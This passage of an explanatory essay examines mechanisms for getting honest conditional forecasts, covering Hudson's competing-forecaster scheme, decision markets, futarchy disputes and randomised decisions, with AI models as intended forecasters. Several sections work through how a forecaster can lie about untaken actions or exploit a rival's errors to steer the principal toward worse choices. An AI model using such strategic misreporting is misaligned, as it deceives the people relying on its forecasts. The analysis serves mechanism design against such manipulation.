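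Suppose the diner orders the chef's special if the forecast chance of a good meal is above 70 per cent, and otherwise orders pasta. The special is good 60 per cent of the time and the pasta 90 per cent. Any forecast above 70 per cent is therefore too high, and any other forecast is too low. As in the hospital example, no honest forecast exists, and adding a second forecaster doesn't create one. Boeken and colleagues prove that this danger is general. If we know only which things can influence which, we can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only when the forecast can't affect the outcome except through the action.

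The remedy is to describe each action in more detail. Once the dish is part of the action, the forecast can no longer affect the order. It may still influence other things, such as how carefully the diner eats or whether they complain, but each added detail reduces this influence. However, 25 restaurants with 40 dishes each make 1,000 options, which is far too many to compare one by one.

### Searching by halves

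Hudson's solution is to split the options into two groups, choose a group, and repeat until one option remains. Suppose the diner has eight dishes to choose from, with these chances of a good meal:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 70% | 45% | 60% | 80% | 20% | 65% |

The diner first asks two forecasters how good the meal will be if the search continues among A to D, and how good it will be if it continues among E to H. The search then takes three comparisons:

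| Comparison | Honest forecasts | Diner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A–D or E–H | 70% or 80% | E–H |
| E–F or G–H | 80% or 65% | E–F |
| E or F | 60% or 80% | F |

After the meal, the diner gives each forecaster the relative score of its forecasts for E–H, E–F and F. The diner does not score the forecasts for the rejected groups.

A group of dishes looks like the kind of vague option that caused trouble at the restaurant. Here, though, the later comparisons determine which dish the diner will eat, and we can work backwards from the last one to see that honesty holds throughout:

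1. The last comparison is between two single dishes. By the theorem for the optimistic rule, the diner takes the better one. If E and F are left, the result is F, and if G and H are left, it is H.
2. The forecasters know this during the second comparison. For them, "E or F" means an 80 per cent chance of a good meal and "G or H" means 65 per cent. The diner is again choosing between two options with known chances, so the same theorem applies.
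3. In the first comparison, A–D likewise means C, at 70 per cent, and E–H means F, at 80 per cent. The theorem applies once more.

Each comparison halves the list, so 1,000 options need ten comparisons and a million need twenty. The groups can be meaningful: the diner could choose a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish, and learn something at each step.

The argument holds only if the forecasters expect the diner to choose well in later comparisons. If they thought the diner would pick E over F at the end, the honest forecast for E–H in the first comparison would be 65 per cent, because the diner would do better to continue with G and H than with E and F. The diner would then choose A–D and end up with C. Random mistakes by the principal cause a different problem, because they make the result depend on how the options are grouped. If the diner picks the worse group one time in ten, they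 end up with F 73 per cent of the time after three comparisons, but 90 per cent of the time after a single comparison between F and all the other options.

Hudson also notes that the proof requires relative scores without any bonus. If the forecasters earned a fee for each comparison and the diner split three dishes into a single dish and a pair, both forecasters would want the diner to choose the pair, because that would lead to a second comparison and another fee. Paying a single fee for the whole search avoids this.

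A capable forecaster can make most of the search unnecessary. In Hudson's shortcut, the diner first asks one forecaster which dish the diner will end up choosing, and the forecaster says F. The diner then makes a single competitive comparison between F, at 80 per cent, and the best of the other dishes, which is C, at 70 per cent. F wins, which ends the search however long the list is.

Only the opening question uses an ordinary score and no rival forecaster. The forecaster has nothing to gain here by naming another dish, although an unconditional forecast would invite manipulation elsewhere. If it named H, the comparison would be between 65 and 80 per cent, and the diner would reject H, continue searching and still end up with F, so only a forecast of F comes true. It seems safest to put this question to a forecaster that takes no part in the comparison, since a forecaster that has named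 F has a stake in F being chosen.

The shortcut leaves the forecaster to find the best option, and the diner learns almost nothing about the other dishes. If the forecaster makes a mistake, the comparison reveals it, and the diner has to search the rest of the list.

### Forecasts with no action attached

Sometimes nobody can list the possible actions, as when a newspaper prints the chance of a bank run and thousands of readers each decide what to do. Competition can still help with an unconditional forecast like this, though much less than with a conditional one.

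Suppose the newspaper prints the first forecaster's report, and the second forecaster reads it and then submits its own report in secret. The first report has already had its effect by then, so the second forecaster does best to report the true probability that has resulted. The first forecaster's expected relative score is therefore minus the divergence between its report and that probability. This score is at most zero, and it is zero only if the published forecast matches the probability that results from printing it.

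This table applies the scheme to the bank run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, with logarithmic scores:

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected score, forecasting alone | Expected relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 | 0 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.252 | −0.015 |

Competition makes the exaggerated report of 97 per cent a losing one and removes the preference for predictable events. But the first forecaster is now indifferent between 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The depositors would much prefer 10, but the payments give the forecaster no reason to choose it over 60 or 90.

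Forecasts of bad outcomes can help to bring them about, even though people try to prevent what they fear. For example, a depositor who reads that a bank run is likely protects their own savings by withdrawing them, which helps to cause the run. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, warns of a similar problem in machine learning. Developers who retrain a model until its predictions stop changing may settle on a stable point that is worse than others they could have reached.

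Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a principal could use such a forecaster only where exactly one self-consistent forecast exists and its outcome is desirable. Heitzig proposes a range of probabilities, which would take the choice away from the forecaster. But a range that covered all three values for the bank would run from 10 to 90 per cent, and depositors would learn very little from it.

When no self-consistent forecast exists, competition may not change the published forecast. In the hospital example, the first forecaster can't avoid a loss, but it loses least, 0.116, by publishing 70 per cent, the same forecast a lone forecaster would publish.

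The newspaper must also decide in advance whose forecast it will print. Suppose both forecasters report at the same time and the newspaper prints one of the two forecasts at random. If one reports 10 per cent, the other gains 0.10 on average by reporting 60 per cent. When the newspaper prints the 60, the chance of a run rises to 60 per cent and the rival's forecast is badly wrong. The gain in that case outweighs the loss when the newspaper prints the 10. A report of 60 per cent also beats a rival's 90, and a report of 50 per cent beats a rival's 60. None of the three honest forecasts is an equilibrium under this rule, because each forecaster can gain by using its own forecast to make its rival's false.

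## Checking that the forecasters know the same things

Hudson's guarantee assumes that every forecaster knows the true chances of each outcome for every action. The proofs still hold if the forecasters all share the same mistaken beliefs, with those beliefs in place of the truth. The principal then takes the action that would be best if the beliefs were correct.

Problems arise when the forecasters know different things. A better informed forecaster gains when the principal takes an action that its rival misjudges. A worse informed forecaster has to allow for two things: its forecast for an action counts only if the principal takes that action, and the principal's choice may depend on things that only the rival knows.

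### Steering towards a rival's mistakes

When one of two forecasters knows the truth and reports it, its own divergence from the truth is zero, so its expected relative score equals its rival's divergence for the action taken. If the rival is honest and equally well informed, this score is zero for every action. Otherwise the score varies between actions, and the informed forecaster prefers the action that its rival forecasts least accurately.

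Suppose forecaster A in the running example knows the true chances, 0.50 and 0.25, while forecaster B sincerely believes they are 0.40 and 0.45. The principal uses the optimistic rule and logarithmic scores.

| A's report | B's report | Principal takes | True chance of success | A expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.45 | action 1 | 50% | +0.020 |
| 0.40, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.45 | action 2 | 25% | +0.086 |

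By lowering its figure for action 1, A more than quadruples its expected score and halves the principal's chance of success. Its only false statement is about an action that the principal doesn't take. B can't check A, because B believes that action 1 is the worse choice. By its own beliefs, B even gains from the decision, since it expects to beat A by 0.094 on action 2. The lie is stable because neither forecaster wants to change its report.

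The mean rule doesn't help. If A is honest, the averages are 0.45 for action 1 and 0.35 for action 2, and the principal takes action 1. If A reports anything below 0.30 for action 1, that average falls below 0.35 and the principal takes action 2.

A can also exploit a rival that is too pessimistic. Suppose B is right about action 1 but believes that action 2 succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. A can then gain 0.094 by exaggerating action 2's chance of success to get it taken, just as it would to expose a lie. But B believes its own forecast and doesn't know that A can exploit it.

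Hudson gives the example of two systems that predict how much a user will enjoy a film. They are equally good, except that one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other then gains whenever the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, even if the user would prefer something else.

The principal can partly check this from the scores. If the forecasters share the same knowledge, each has an expected score of zero in equilibrium, so one that keeps winning probably knows something its rival doesn't. In the second row of the table, A's average winnings reach twice their chance variation after about 80 decisions. An even record is weaker evidence, because two forecasters that each exploit the other's mistakes could also finish level.

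### When the choice of action is news

The second failure affects the less informed forecaster, and it occurs even if the better informed one is honest. Suppose action 1's probability of success is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and only A can see which it is. B's honest forecast for action 1 is therefore 0.50. Everyone knows that action 2 succeeds with probability 0.55.

Under the optimistic rule, the principal takes action 1 if either forecaster gives it more than 0.55. If A reports what it sees and B reports 0.50, the principal takes action 1 only when its chance of success is 0.8. B's forecast never counts in the bad case, so B does better to raise it:

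| B's report for action 1 | B's loss if the chance is 0.8 | B's loss if the chance is 0.2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.193 | 0 | 0.096 |
| just under 0.55 | 0.138 | 0 | 0.069 |
| just over 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.258 | 0.198 |

B would like to report 0.8, the chance of success given that the principal takes action 1. But if B reports more than 0.55, the principal takes action 1 in the bad case too. So B reports just below 0.55.

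The principal learns nothing about action 1 from that figure. If action 2 succeeded 45 per cent of the time instead, B would do best to report just under 0.45 for action 1, which would cut its average loss from 0.193 to 0.129.

In the 45 per cent version, the lie improves the decision. An honest forecast of 0.50 from B would make the principal take action 1 even when A knows it will probably fail, because a principal using the optimistic rule ignores bad news that only one forecaster has. This is a good reason not to use the optimistic rule with forecasters that hold different information, even if they are all honest.

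The mean rule can do worse. In the version where action 2 succeeds 55 per cent of the time, suppose B honestly reports 0.50 for action 1 and 0.55 for action 2. When A sees that action 1 is bad, it can report the true 0.20 for action 1 and a false 0.10 for action 2. The averages are then 0.35 and 0.325, so the principal takes action 1 and A gains 0.193. A also gets the principal to take action 1 when it is good, so the principal succeeds half the time overall. The principal would succeed 67.5 per cent of the time if A were honest, and 55 per cent if the principal ignored both forecasters and always took action 2.

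### The dispute over conditional prices

People have long argued about the same selection effect in conditional markets, where a contract pays 1 if an action succeeds and refunds the buyer if nobody takes the action. Supporters want to read the price as the chance that the action would succeed, but critics say it is the chance of success *given that somebody chose the action*, which includes whatever the choice reveals. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a forum post from 2015, argued that such prices could lead a government to the wrong decision.

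The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), dates his proposal to guide decisions with these markets to 1999. He calls the idea futarchy when governments use it, and says that he has discussed the selection problem from the start. His post replies to the blogger Dynomight, who had devised a test with two coins:

- Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way. There is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads.
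- Each coin has its own conditional market. The organiser flips the coin with the higher closing price and refunds all trades on the other.
- A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is.

Coin A is the better bet until the organiser reveals whether coin B is the tails coin. But anyone who buys coin B gets their money back if it is, because its price will then collapse and the organiser will flip coin A. A contract on coin B is therefore worth far more than 0.59. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders quickly pushed coin B up to 90 per cent in these markets, which were set up by Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold.

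The closing prices were sound, because by then everyone knew the truth about coin B. Dynomight therefore proposed a second version in which the markets may close without warning. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that they close at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the coin. Half the time, then, the markets close first, the organiser flips coin B, and a contract on it pays 0.59 on average. The other half of the time, the contract pays 1 if coin B is the heads coin and gives a refund if it isn't. Leaving out the refunds, a contract is worth

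(0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74.

The price of coin B stays above that of coin A until the decision, so the organiser flips the wrong coin. Little is lost when coin B's chance of heads is 59 per cent and coin A's is 60. But by the same calculation, a trick coin with only a 45 per cent chance of being the heads coin would trade at 0.62, still above coin A.

Hanson accepts that both versions give badly biased prices. He argues that the bias arises only if traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then somebody decides. He proposes breaking up this sequence. If the decision time is uncertain, the organiser can hold a market just before each possible decision, with three options: coin A, coin B and waiting. In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he also advises organisers to let insiders trade, announce the decision time, and let the market decide where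 possible. He thinks the problem is rare overall.

When forecasters report simultaneously, as in the example with A and B, B has to fix its forecast before seeing A's report. The principal then decides after reading the new information in that report. Hanson's remedy would require B to revise its forecast after hearing from A.

Defenders of conditional markets have another reply. A trader may reason that if a price ends up above the threshold, other people must know something good about that option. This reasoning fails when the trader's own bid pushes the price over the threshold, because that price is no evidence of what anyone else knows. So traders may overprice options that look unlikely to win, but they should not push a bad option into first place. B likewise raises its forecast to just under 0.55 and stops.

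This reply works for B because B knows exactly where the threshold is, but it doesn't work for the second coin test, where coin B is above coin A and people who buy it at 0.74 still break even on average.

### A statue and a coin toss

More recent critics argue that the market can create the problem even when no organiser reveals secrets. They imagine a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. The statue is a waste of money, but traders may believe that a country approves such things only when its economy is strong. Contracts on approval then pay out mostly in good times, and traders value them accordingly.

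Suppose that a strong economy is worth 100 and a weak one 50, that each is equally likely, and that the statue costs 2. If the market approves the statue 60 per cent of the time in a strong economy and 40 per cent of the time in a weak one, then the contracts are worth:

- **Approval:** 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 − 2 = 78
- **Rejection:** 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70

The prices favour the statue by 8, although building it does only harm. In the critics' other example, a bailout would help the economy, but traders mark it down because approving it would suggest that a crisis is coming.

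The argument depends on the decision staying uncertain while people trade. If everyone can see that the market will approve the statue, approval gives no information about the economy and the first price falls to 73. But contracts on rejection will then be refunded, so nobody loses money by still valuing them at 70. The mistaken belief about what rejection would mean survives because nobody tests it, just as a joint lie about an action can survive if the action is never taken.

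Both sides agree that random decisions would break the link between the choice and what people know, but they disagree about how much randomness this takes. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests rejecting 5 per cent of otherwise successful proposals at random, to get good estimates of what happens without them. In the statue example, this raises the rejection price only from 70 to about 70.5, because most rejections still happen for the usual reasons. If the principal used coin tosses instead, it would have to make more than 80 per cent of decisions that way before the prices turned against the statue.

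A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that it is better to let contracts count only when the decision was random. Their prices then measure what the action causes, however rare the random decisions are. The critics reply that this makes manipulation cheap. Suppose contracts count 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise a government usually hires whichever of two firms has the higher price. A firm could push up its own price and win the job about 79 per cent of the time, while risking its money on only one decision in 200. To correct the price, honest traders would have to tie up just as much money for an equally small chance of being paid.

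Supporters answer that an organiser could run a thousand markets at once and announce that only one, drawn at random, will count. Traders could then use the same money in all of them. This deals with the cost of tying up money, but the firm still risks far less than it could win.

The critics seem right that a forecast that counts only if someone chooses the action doesn't generally measure what the action would cause. Hanson is right that it does if the forecasts already reflect everything that affects the decision. For competing forecasters, that condition is again that they know the same things.

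### Using copies, or rivals of equal ability

For AI systems, the most direct way to ensure that both forecasters know the same things is to make two copies of one model compete and give them the same documents and tools. Neither copy can then find gaps in the other's knowledge. Hudson adds that each copy must treat the other's report as outside its control.

Copies can still make the same mistakes, and the competition won't reveal them. If both estimate a drug's success rate at 60 per cent when it is really 30, they both score zero and the principal prescribes the drug. So even when the competition gives copies an incentive to be honest, it doesn't give the principal a second opinion.

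In toy experiments, Hudson made one model produce two different predictions by using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model. The differences didn't lead to dishonesty, and Hudson counts this as evidence about forecasters with different information. The evidence is limited because dropout makes the predictions differ at random, so neither copy has the lasting advantage on particular actions that A exploited in the first example.

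Another suggestion is to change the inputs slightly. A film recommender that reads a thousand of a user's ratings could receive two versions of the list, each with ten randomly chosen ratings changed. Neither version would have a predictable advantage. Hudson replied that small changes to the input might change the output a lot, and that forecasters who anticipate this might distort their predictions.

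If copies aren't available, the principal can look for rivals of similar ability. Hudson hopes that comparably capable models will hold similar beliefs, which would make a rival's weaknesses hard to guess and leave little to gain from guessing them.

We can bound the damage when the principal uses the optimistic rule and quadratic scores, and cares only about the chance of success. Suppose A knows the truth, and B is honest and never wrong by more than e.

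1. A can always get at least zero by being honest. It will therefore never steer the principal to an action on which its own forecast is further from the truth than B's. Both forecasts for the action taken are within e of the truth.
2. The principal takes this action only if it looks at least as good as B's forecast for the best action, which is at most e too low.
3. The action taken is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one.

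If B is never wrong by more than two percentage points, the principal loses at most four percentage points. As B's maximum error e gets smaller, A's possible gain shrinks faster than the principal's possible loss, because the gain can't exceed e², which is 0.0004 here. A small disincentive to lie might then be enough to keep A honest.

But e is B's largest error on any action, not its average error. B may badly misjudge a few actions out of a thousand, and A has a strong incentive to find them. Hudson regards similar ability as a stopgap and doesn't expect it to be enough for sufficiently powerful models.

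### Letting the forecasters compare notes

Forecasters that start with different information could share it before the principal decides. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same beliefs, and each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their probabilities must be equal. Hudson conjectured in 2024 that something similar holds for competing forecasters. If they start from the same beliefs and then receive private information, some combination of payment and decision rule should make their beliefs converge to the best summary of everything they collectively know as they repeatedly announce forecasts in public.

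Hudson has not proved this, and the main obstacle is that a forecaster may lie in an early round to mislead its rival in a later one. For instance, in the example with the uncertain action 1, suppose the forecasters report twice, the principal decides by the optimistic rule after the second round, and B believes whatever A says in the first.

If only the second round counts, A has no reason to tell the truth in the first. When A sees that action 1 is bad, it can report 0.8 in the first round. In the second round, B repeats 0.8 and A switches to the true 0.2. The principal follows B's forecast and takes action 1, and A scores 0.832, compared with 0 if it had been honest.

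The principal could try to prevent this by scoring both rounds. A then loses 0.639 in the first round by falsely reporting 0.8 while B honestly reports 0.50. But A still gains 0.832 in the second, for a net gain of 0.193. A's loss from lying cancels out because B repeats the false figure in the second round and loses just as much on it. A is left with the difference in score between its own final forecast and B's original one, as long as it can get action 1 taken.

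A sensible B would not be so trusting. But if B ignores the first round, the forecasters share nothing and the original problem returns. B might instead give A's announcements some weight, and A might lie some of the time. Proving the conjecture would require finding payments that eliminate the lies after enough rounds. Hudson notes that a comparable result about markets took a major economics paper to establish.

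### One recommends and the other forecasts

Oesterheld suggested a simpler way to use two forecasters, which works even if they know different things:

1. The first forecaster recommends an action.
2. The second predicts the outcome of that action.
3. The principal takes the recommended action and sees what happens.
4. The first forecaster receives a share of the value of the result, and the second receives an ordinary proper score.

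The recommender wants the best action, and the forecaster can't affect which action the principal takes. So neither gains from the other's ignorance.

This solves the second failure completely. If A is the recommender, it recommends action 1 when that action's chance of success is 0.8, and action 2 otherwise. The choice of action still reveals information, but B now gets the recommendation before forecasting, so when A recommends action 1, B can infer that the chance is 0.8 and honestly forecasts that.

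In the first example, the result depends on which forecaster recommends the action. If A recommends, the principal takes action 1 and succeeds half the time, although B's forecast of 0.40 is a little low. If B recommends, the principal takes action 2, and A correctly predicts a 25 per cent chance of success. The principal might then want to reject the recommendation. But if it can do so, A's forecast affects the decision again, and A has a reason to distort it. The principal must therefore decide in advance which forecaster judges the options better, and then follow that forecaster's recommendation.

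The basic scheme doesn't combine what the two forecasters know. Oesterheld suggests asking the recommender to predict the value of the result and rewarding the forecaster for improving on that prediction. The forecaster then starts from what the recommender knows. Letting the recommender read forecasts for every action before it chooses would be more useful, but it would give the forecaster a reason to mislead the recommender.

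Because the recommender is rewarded for results, it gains from anything that raises the principal's rating. If the principal can accept this and knows which forecaster understands the options better, it should probably prefer Oesterheld's scheme to zero-sum competition whenever the forecasters' information differs.

### Giving every action a chance

Making the decision at random and correcting the scores fixes both failures without ratings. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) applies this method to a group that must choose a project, such as the shareholders of a non-profit company voting on a plan that affects the climate. The members first forecast each project's effects on outsiders, by wagering against each other or trading in a market. They then buy votes, at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. The mechanism draws a project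 at random. Every project has some chance, and those with more votes have much better odds.

After the draw, the mechanism divides each forecasting payment by the probability of drawing the chosen project, as Chen and colleagues did for a single forecaster. With relative scores, a forecaster's expected payment is then the sum of its expected relative scores for all the projects, regardless of how likely the principal is to choose each one.

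In the first example, A then expects 0.020 + 0.086 = 0.106 from reporting honestly. If it lowers its forecast for action 1 to 0.40, it gives up the 0.020 and gains nothing. In the second example, B's forecast for action 1 counts equally in the good and bad cases. B therefore does best to report its real belief of 0.50, which gives an average loss of 0.193, compared with 0.198 for reporting 0.55.

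Monroe and Waggoner study a harder problem, in which the forecasters are group members who also care which project wins and might exaggerate a project's benefits to get it chosen. Larger forecasting stakes increase the penalty for exaggerating, so the designer can bring the forecasts as close to the truth as desired, but never make them exactly truthful. They prove that with two projects, the worst equilibrium achieves nearly all of the best possible total benefit when no single member's interest is large compared with that total. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as the −2/5 power of the ratio of the total to the largest individual interest. They assume that members know one another's preferences and that the group can later measure the chosen project's effects or a good proxy for them.

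A principal willing to sometimes take any action, even a terrible one, can keep a forecaster honest without competition. Relative scores still let the principal pay several forecasters from a fixed budget and learn what each one knows.

Hudson's milder scheme, which chooses at random from only the acceptable actions, doesn't ensure honest forecasts when the forecasters know different things. Suppose the principal in the second example considers only actions that at least one forecaster rates at 0.40 or higher, and divides each score by the probability of choosing that action. If B honestly reports 0.50 for action 1, that action always qualifies, and B loses 0.193 on average. If B reports just under 0.40, action 1 is excluded whenever A sees that it is bad, and B's average loss falls to 0.167.

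A principal with repeated cases can leave the rival out of each forecaster's payment and charge each forecaster for its own estimated divergence. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) restates this remedy. In the first example, A would expect a charge of zero for an honest forecast of either action, so it would gain nothing from B's ignorance.

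This removes the first failure but not the second. If the principal still decides by the optimistic rule, B's forecast for action 1 again counts only when A sees that the action is good. B's average penalty under the quadratic rule is 0.045 if it reports 0.50, but 0.031 if it reports just under 0.55. Boeken and colleagues' method therefore works best with one forecaster that has all the relevant information.

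### Is there a general solution?

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a combination of payment and decision rule that would keep forecasters honest whatever each of them knew, but did not find one. In a final report posted on the funding site Manifund, Hudson calls this the only hoped-for result the project failed to deliver. Hudson believes a solution is unlikely to exist without unrealistic further assumptions.

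The selection effect explains much of this pessimism. Suppose the bad case for action 1 in the second example is 0.4 instead of 0.2. B's belief about action 1 then rises from 0.50 to 0.60. But a principal that takes the best action given what A knows still takes action 1 only when its chance is 0.8. It therefore sees the same outcomes in both versions and can't use them to reward B for reporting 0.50 in one and 0.60 in the other. Under the optimistic rule, B reports just under 0.55 in both. The principal can tell the two beliefs apart only by sometimes taking action 1 when A advises against it.

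This rules out a strict reward for honesty about every belief, unless the principal takes actions that it has good reason to avoid. A weaker guarantee is still possible. The principal might reach the best decision even with forecasts that are wrong in predictable ways, as it did under the optimistic rule when B reported just under 0.55. Repeated reports might also remove the differences in knowledge, as Hudson conjectured.

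As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of that conjecture. The published version of Hudson's paper leaves private information to future work. It suggests studying how forecasters learn from one another's information over many rounds, using measures of how much each could have gained by reporting differently. The 2026 paper by Hudson, Sosis and Petrov still assumes that both forecasters hold the same beliefs.

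## Choosing between simultaneous reports and a market

In Hudson's scheme, the forecasters report at the same time and can't see each other's figures. A principal could instead let them trade in a market, where each sees the current price and can move it. Forecasters who know different things can then learn from one another. But a market restores their motive to steer the decision, unless the principal chooses partly at random.

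### How a decision market works

A decision market consists of one conditional market for each action, and the organiser cancels all trades on the actions that the principal doesn't take. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* uses the example of a government that wants to know whether moving its troops would lead to war. Each dollar buys both a "move" voucher, worth a dollar if the troops move, and a "stay" voucher, worth a dollar if they stay. Traders use move vouchers to bet on whether a move will lead to war. If the troops stay, these bets are cancelled automatically, because the move vouchers become worthless and the traders exchange their stay vouchers for their original dollars.

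Hanson lists thin markets among the likely problems, since each action's market may attract few traders. An organiser can deal with this by using an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade. In Hanson's version, the program starts with an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with their own. The trader then receives

score of the new forecast − score of the forecast it replaced.

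This amounts to buying shares at a price that rises with each purchase. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who raises a forecast from 60 to 70 per cent gains 0.154 if the event happens and loses 0.288 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70 per cent, the trader gains 0.022 on average.

The score of each intermediate forecast counts once as a gain and once as a loss, so the organiser's total payment is the score of the final forecast minus the score of the opening one. If a market on an event with two outcomes opens at 50 per cent, the organiser pays at most 0.693, however many people trade. This subsidy gives people a reason to trade even when nobody else wants to bet.

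### Why traders steer the decision

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets stand at 60 per cent for developer A and 80 per cent for developer B. A trader believes the correct figures are 70 and 80 per cent.

If the trader honestly raises A to 70, the manager hires B and cancels the trade on A, so the trader earns nothing. But if the trader also pushes B down to 69, the manager hires A and the trader expects to gain 0.022. The trader loses nothing on the false trade on B because the manager cancels it. Hiring A instead of B lowers the project's chance of finishing on time from 80 to 70 per cent.

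Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule prevents this kind of manipulation when the principal uses the max rule. This result is broader than their theorem for a single forecaster, which covers only symmetric rules. Their remedy for a single forecaster, the quadratic rule with a one-unit bonus for success, fails in a market because the bonus is in both the trader's score and the score of the forecast it replaced, and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The trader would still expect 0.01 if the manager hires A and nothing if the manager hires B. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda, still describes making real decisions through such markets as a hard problem.

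Traders in a market effectively compete against the forecast they replace, and profit most from the action on which that forecast is most wrong. Hudson's proof relies on rivals who would correct their own false forecasts when they would gain from doing so, but the opening price has no owner who would correct it.

Suppose both markets in the running example open at 50 per cent. That price is right for action 1 but too high for action 2, which succeeds only 25 per cent of the time. A trader who corrects action 2 and leaves action 1 alone earns nothing, because the principal takes action 1. If the trader also lowers action 1 to 20 per cent, the principal takes action 2 and the trader expects to earn 0.131. The lone forecaster gained the same amount from the same lie, because with one trader and an opening price of 50 per cent in every market, the trader's payoff is the lone forecaster's score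 plus 0.693.

A second informed trader can undo the lie by raising the price of action 1 back to 50 per cent. Action 1 is then chosen, and the second trader gains the 0.223 that the manipulator loses. The manipulator therefore expects to gain from lying only if fairly sure of trading last, with less than a 37 per cent chance that somebody will correct the price in time. Lowering the price only to 24 per cent risks a smaller loss and raises that threshold to 45 per cent.

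The second trader makes manipulation risky, but the subsidy still gives both traders a shared interest in the principal taking the wrong action. The organiser will pay them up to 0.131 on average if the principal takes action 2, and nothing if it takes action 1. They would therefore earn more by leaving the false price in place and splitting the money. Relative scores would remove this shared gain because the traders' scores would sum to zero whichever action the principal took.

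### Markets that decide at random

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honest reporting the strictly best choice in each trade if and only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The organiser divides each payment by the probability of the action taken, as in their scheme for one forecaster.

A trader in a market faces an extra difficulty, because later trades can change that probability. The division solves this too, because the final probability, whatever it is, cancels out of the trader's expected payment. In the running example, a trader who corrects action 2 expects to gain 0.131 however rarely the principal takes it. If the trader also lowered action 1 to 20 per cent, they would lose 0.223 on average, more than the whole gain. Each market then gives traders the same incentives as an ordinary prediction market whose outcome the organiser always observes.

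The organiser's budget limits how rarely it can take a bad action. In the running example, a trader who lowers the forecast for action 2 from 50 to 25 per cent earns up to 0.405 before the division. If the organiser can pay at most 10, it must take action 2 with a probability of at least 0.405/10, or about 4 per cent. The principal's chance of success is then 49 per cent instead of 50. Halving the risk of taking action 2 doubles the budget the organiser needs, so no finite budget can eliminate the risk.

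The guarantee covers one trade at a time. Someone who trades repeatedly may still bluff early to mislead the others and profit from their mistakes later, as in an ordinary prediction market. Chen and colleagues also doubt that a manager would hire the slower developer because of a random draw.

Their design also had a practical drawback, since traders would need contracts with variable payouts or large upfront costs. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version that works through ordinary buying and selling of contracts, with the same expected payoffs but possibly a different variance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, then simulated learning agents that each held part of the information needed for a choice. The market's payments let the agents learn to solve the problem together.

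Researchers have also used a randomised decision market to choose which published experiments to repeat. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, gave 162 social scientists 50 dollars each to trade on whether 41 findings would replicate. They promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. They scaled up the payoffs on the two random studies to offset the low chance of being chosen. Of the 12 highest-priced studies, 83 per cent replicated, compared with 33 per cent of the 12 lowest-priced.

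The prices were clearly informative, but Holzmeister and colleagues did not run a comparison market without the random draw, so we can't tell whether the draw made traders more honest. Random choice was also unusually low-risk here, because repeating a study that nobody would have picked wastes some money but doesn't harm a patient or ruin a company.

### Removing the subsidy

Oesterheld compared Hudson's scheme with Hanson's decision markets and found two important differences. Hudson doesn't subsidise the forecasters' competition, and has the principal resolve disagreements optimistically, whereas Hanson presumably meant the principal to use the market price.

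The running example shows why both matter. Without a subsidised opening price, the only mistakes the forecasters can exploit are each other's. Under the optimistic rule, a forecaster can't erase a rival's favourable forecast for action 1, but a trader who moves a market price replaces all earlier forecasts. An optimistic market would therefore have to record each trader's latest forecast instead of a single price.

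The no-trade argument implies that less informed people should stay out of an open market without a subsidy, and paying everyone a fixed fee would attract people who only want the fee. Hudson's scheme avoids this because the principal chooses the forecasters.

Oesterheld points out that a decision auction relies on optimism too. The principal sells the right to make the decision to the highest bidder and then pays the winner in proportion to how well things turn out. Suppose actions 1 and 2 have a 50 and 25 per cent chance of success. Forecaster A knows this, but forecaster B believes the chances are 40 and 45 per cent. If the principal pays 1 for a success, A will bid up to 0.50 and B up to 0.45. A wins, pays B's bid of 0.45, and takes action 1. Under relative scores, A did better in this situation by steering the principal to action 2. But an overconfident forecaster can also win the auction.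 If B had believed that action 2 succeeds 60 per cent of the time, B would have won and taken the wrong action. The principal must also be willing to pay for results.

### The disaster that nobody tests

A market can keep making bad choices even if no trader gains from them, as with the agent that takes 5 when it could have 10. Scott Garrabrant found this problem while studying logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will do. The probabilities are the prices in a market where many simple programs bet against each other.

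In that example, the agent's utility is a tenth of the amount it takes, and it picks whichever option the market values more. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking 5 gives a utility of 0.5, which is true, and that taking 10 gives a utility of about zero, which is false. The agent therefore takes 5, and the bets about 10 are void, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat them in every round. Other traders may value the 10 correctly, but they have too little money to move the price.

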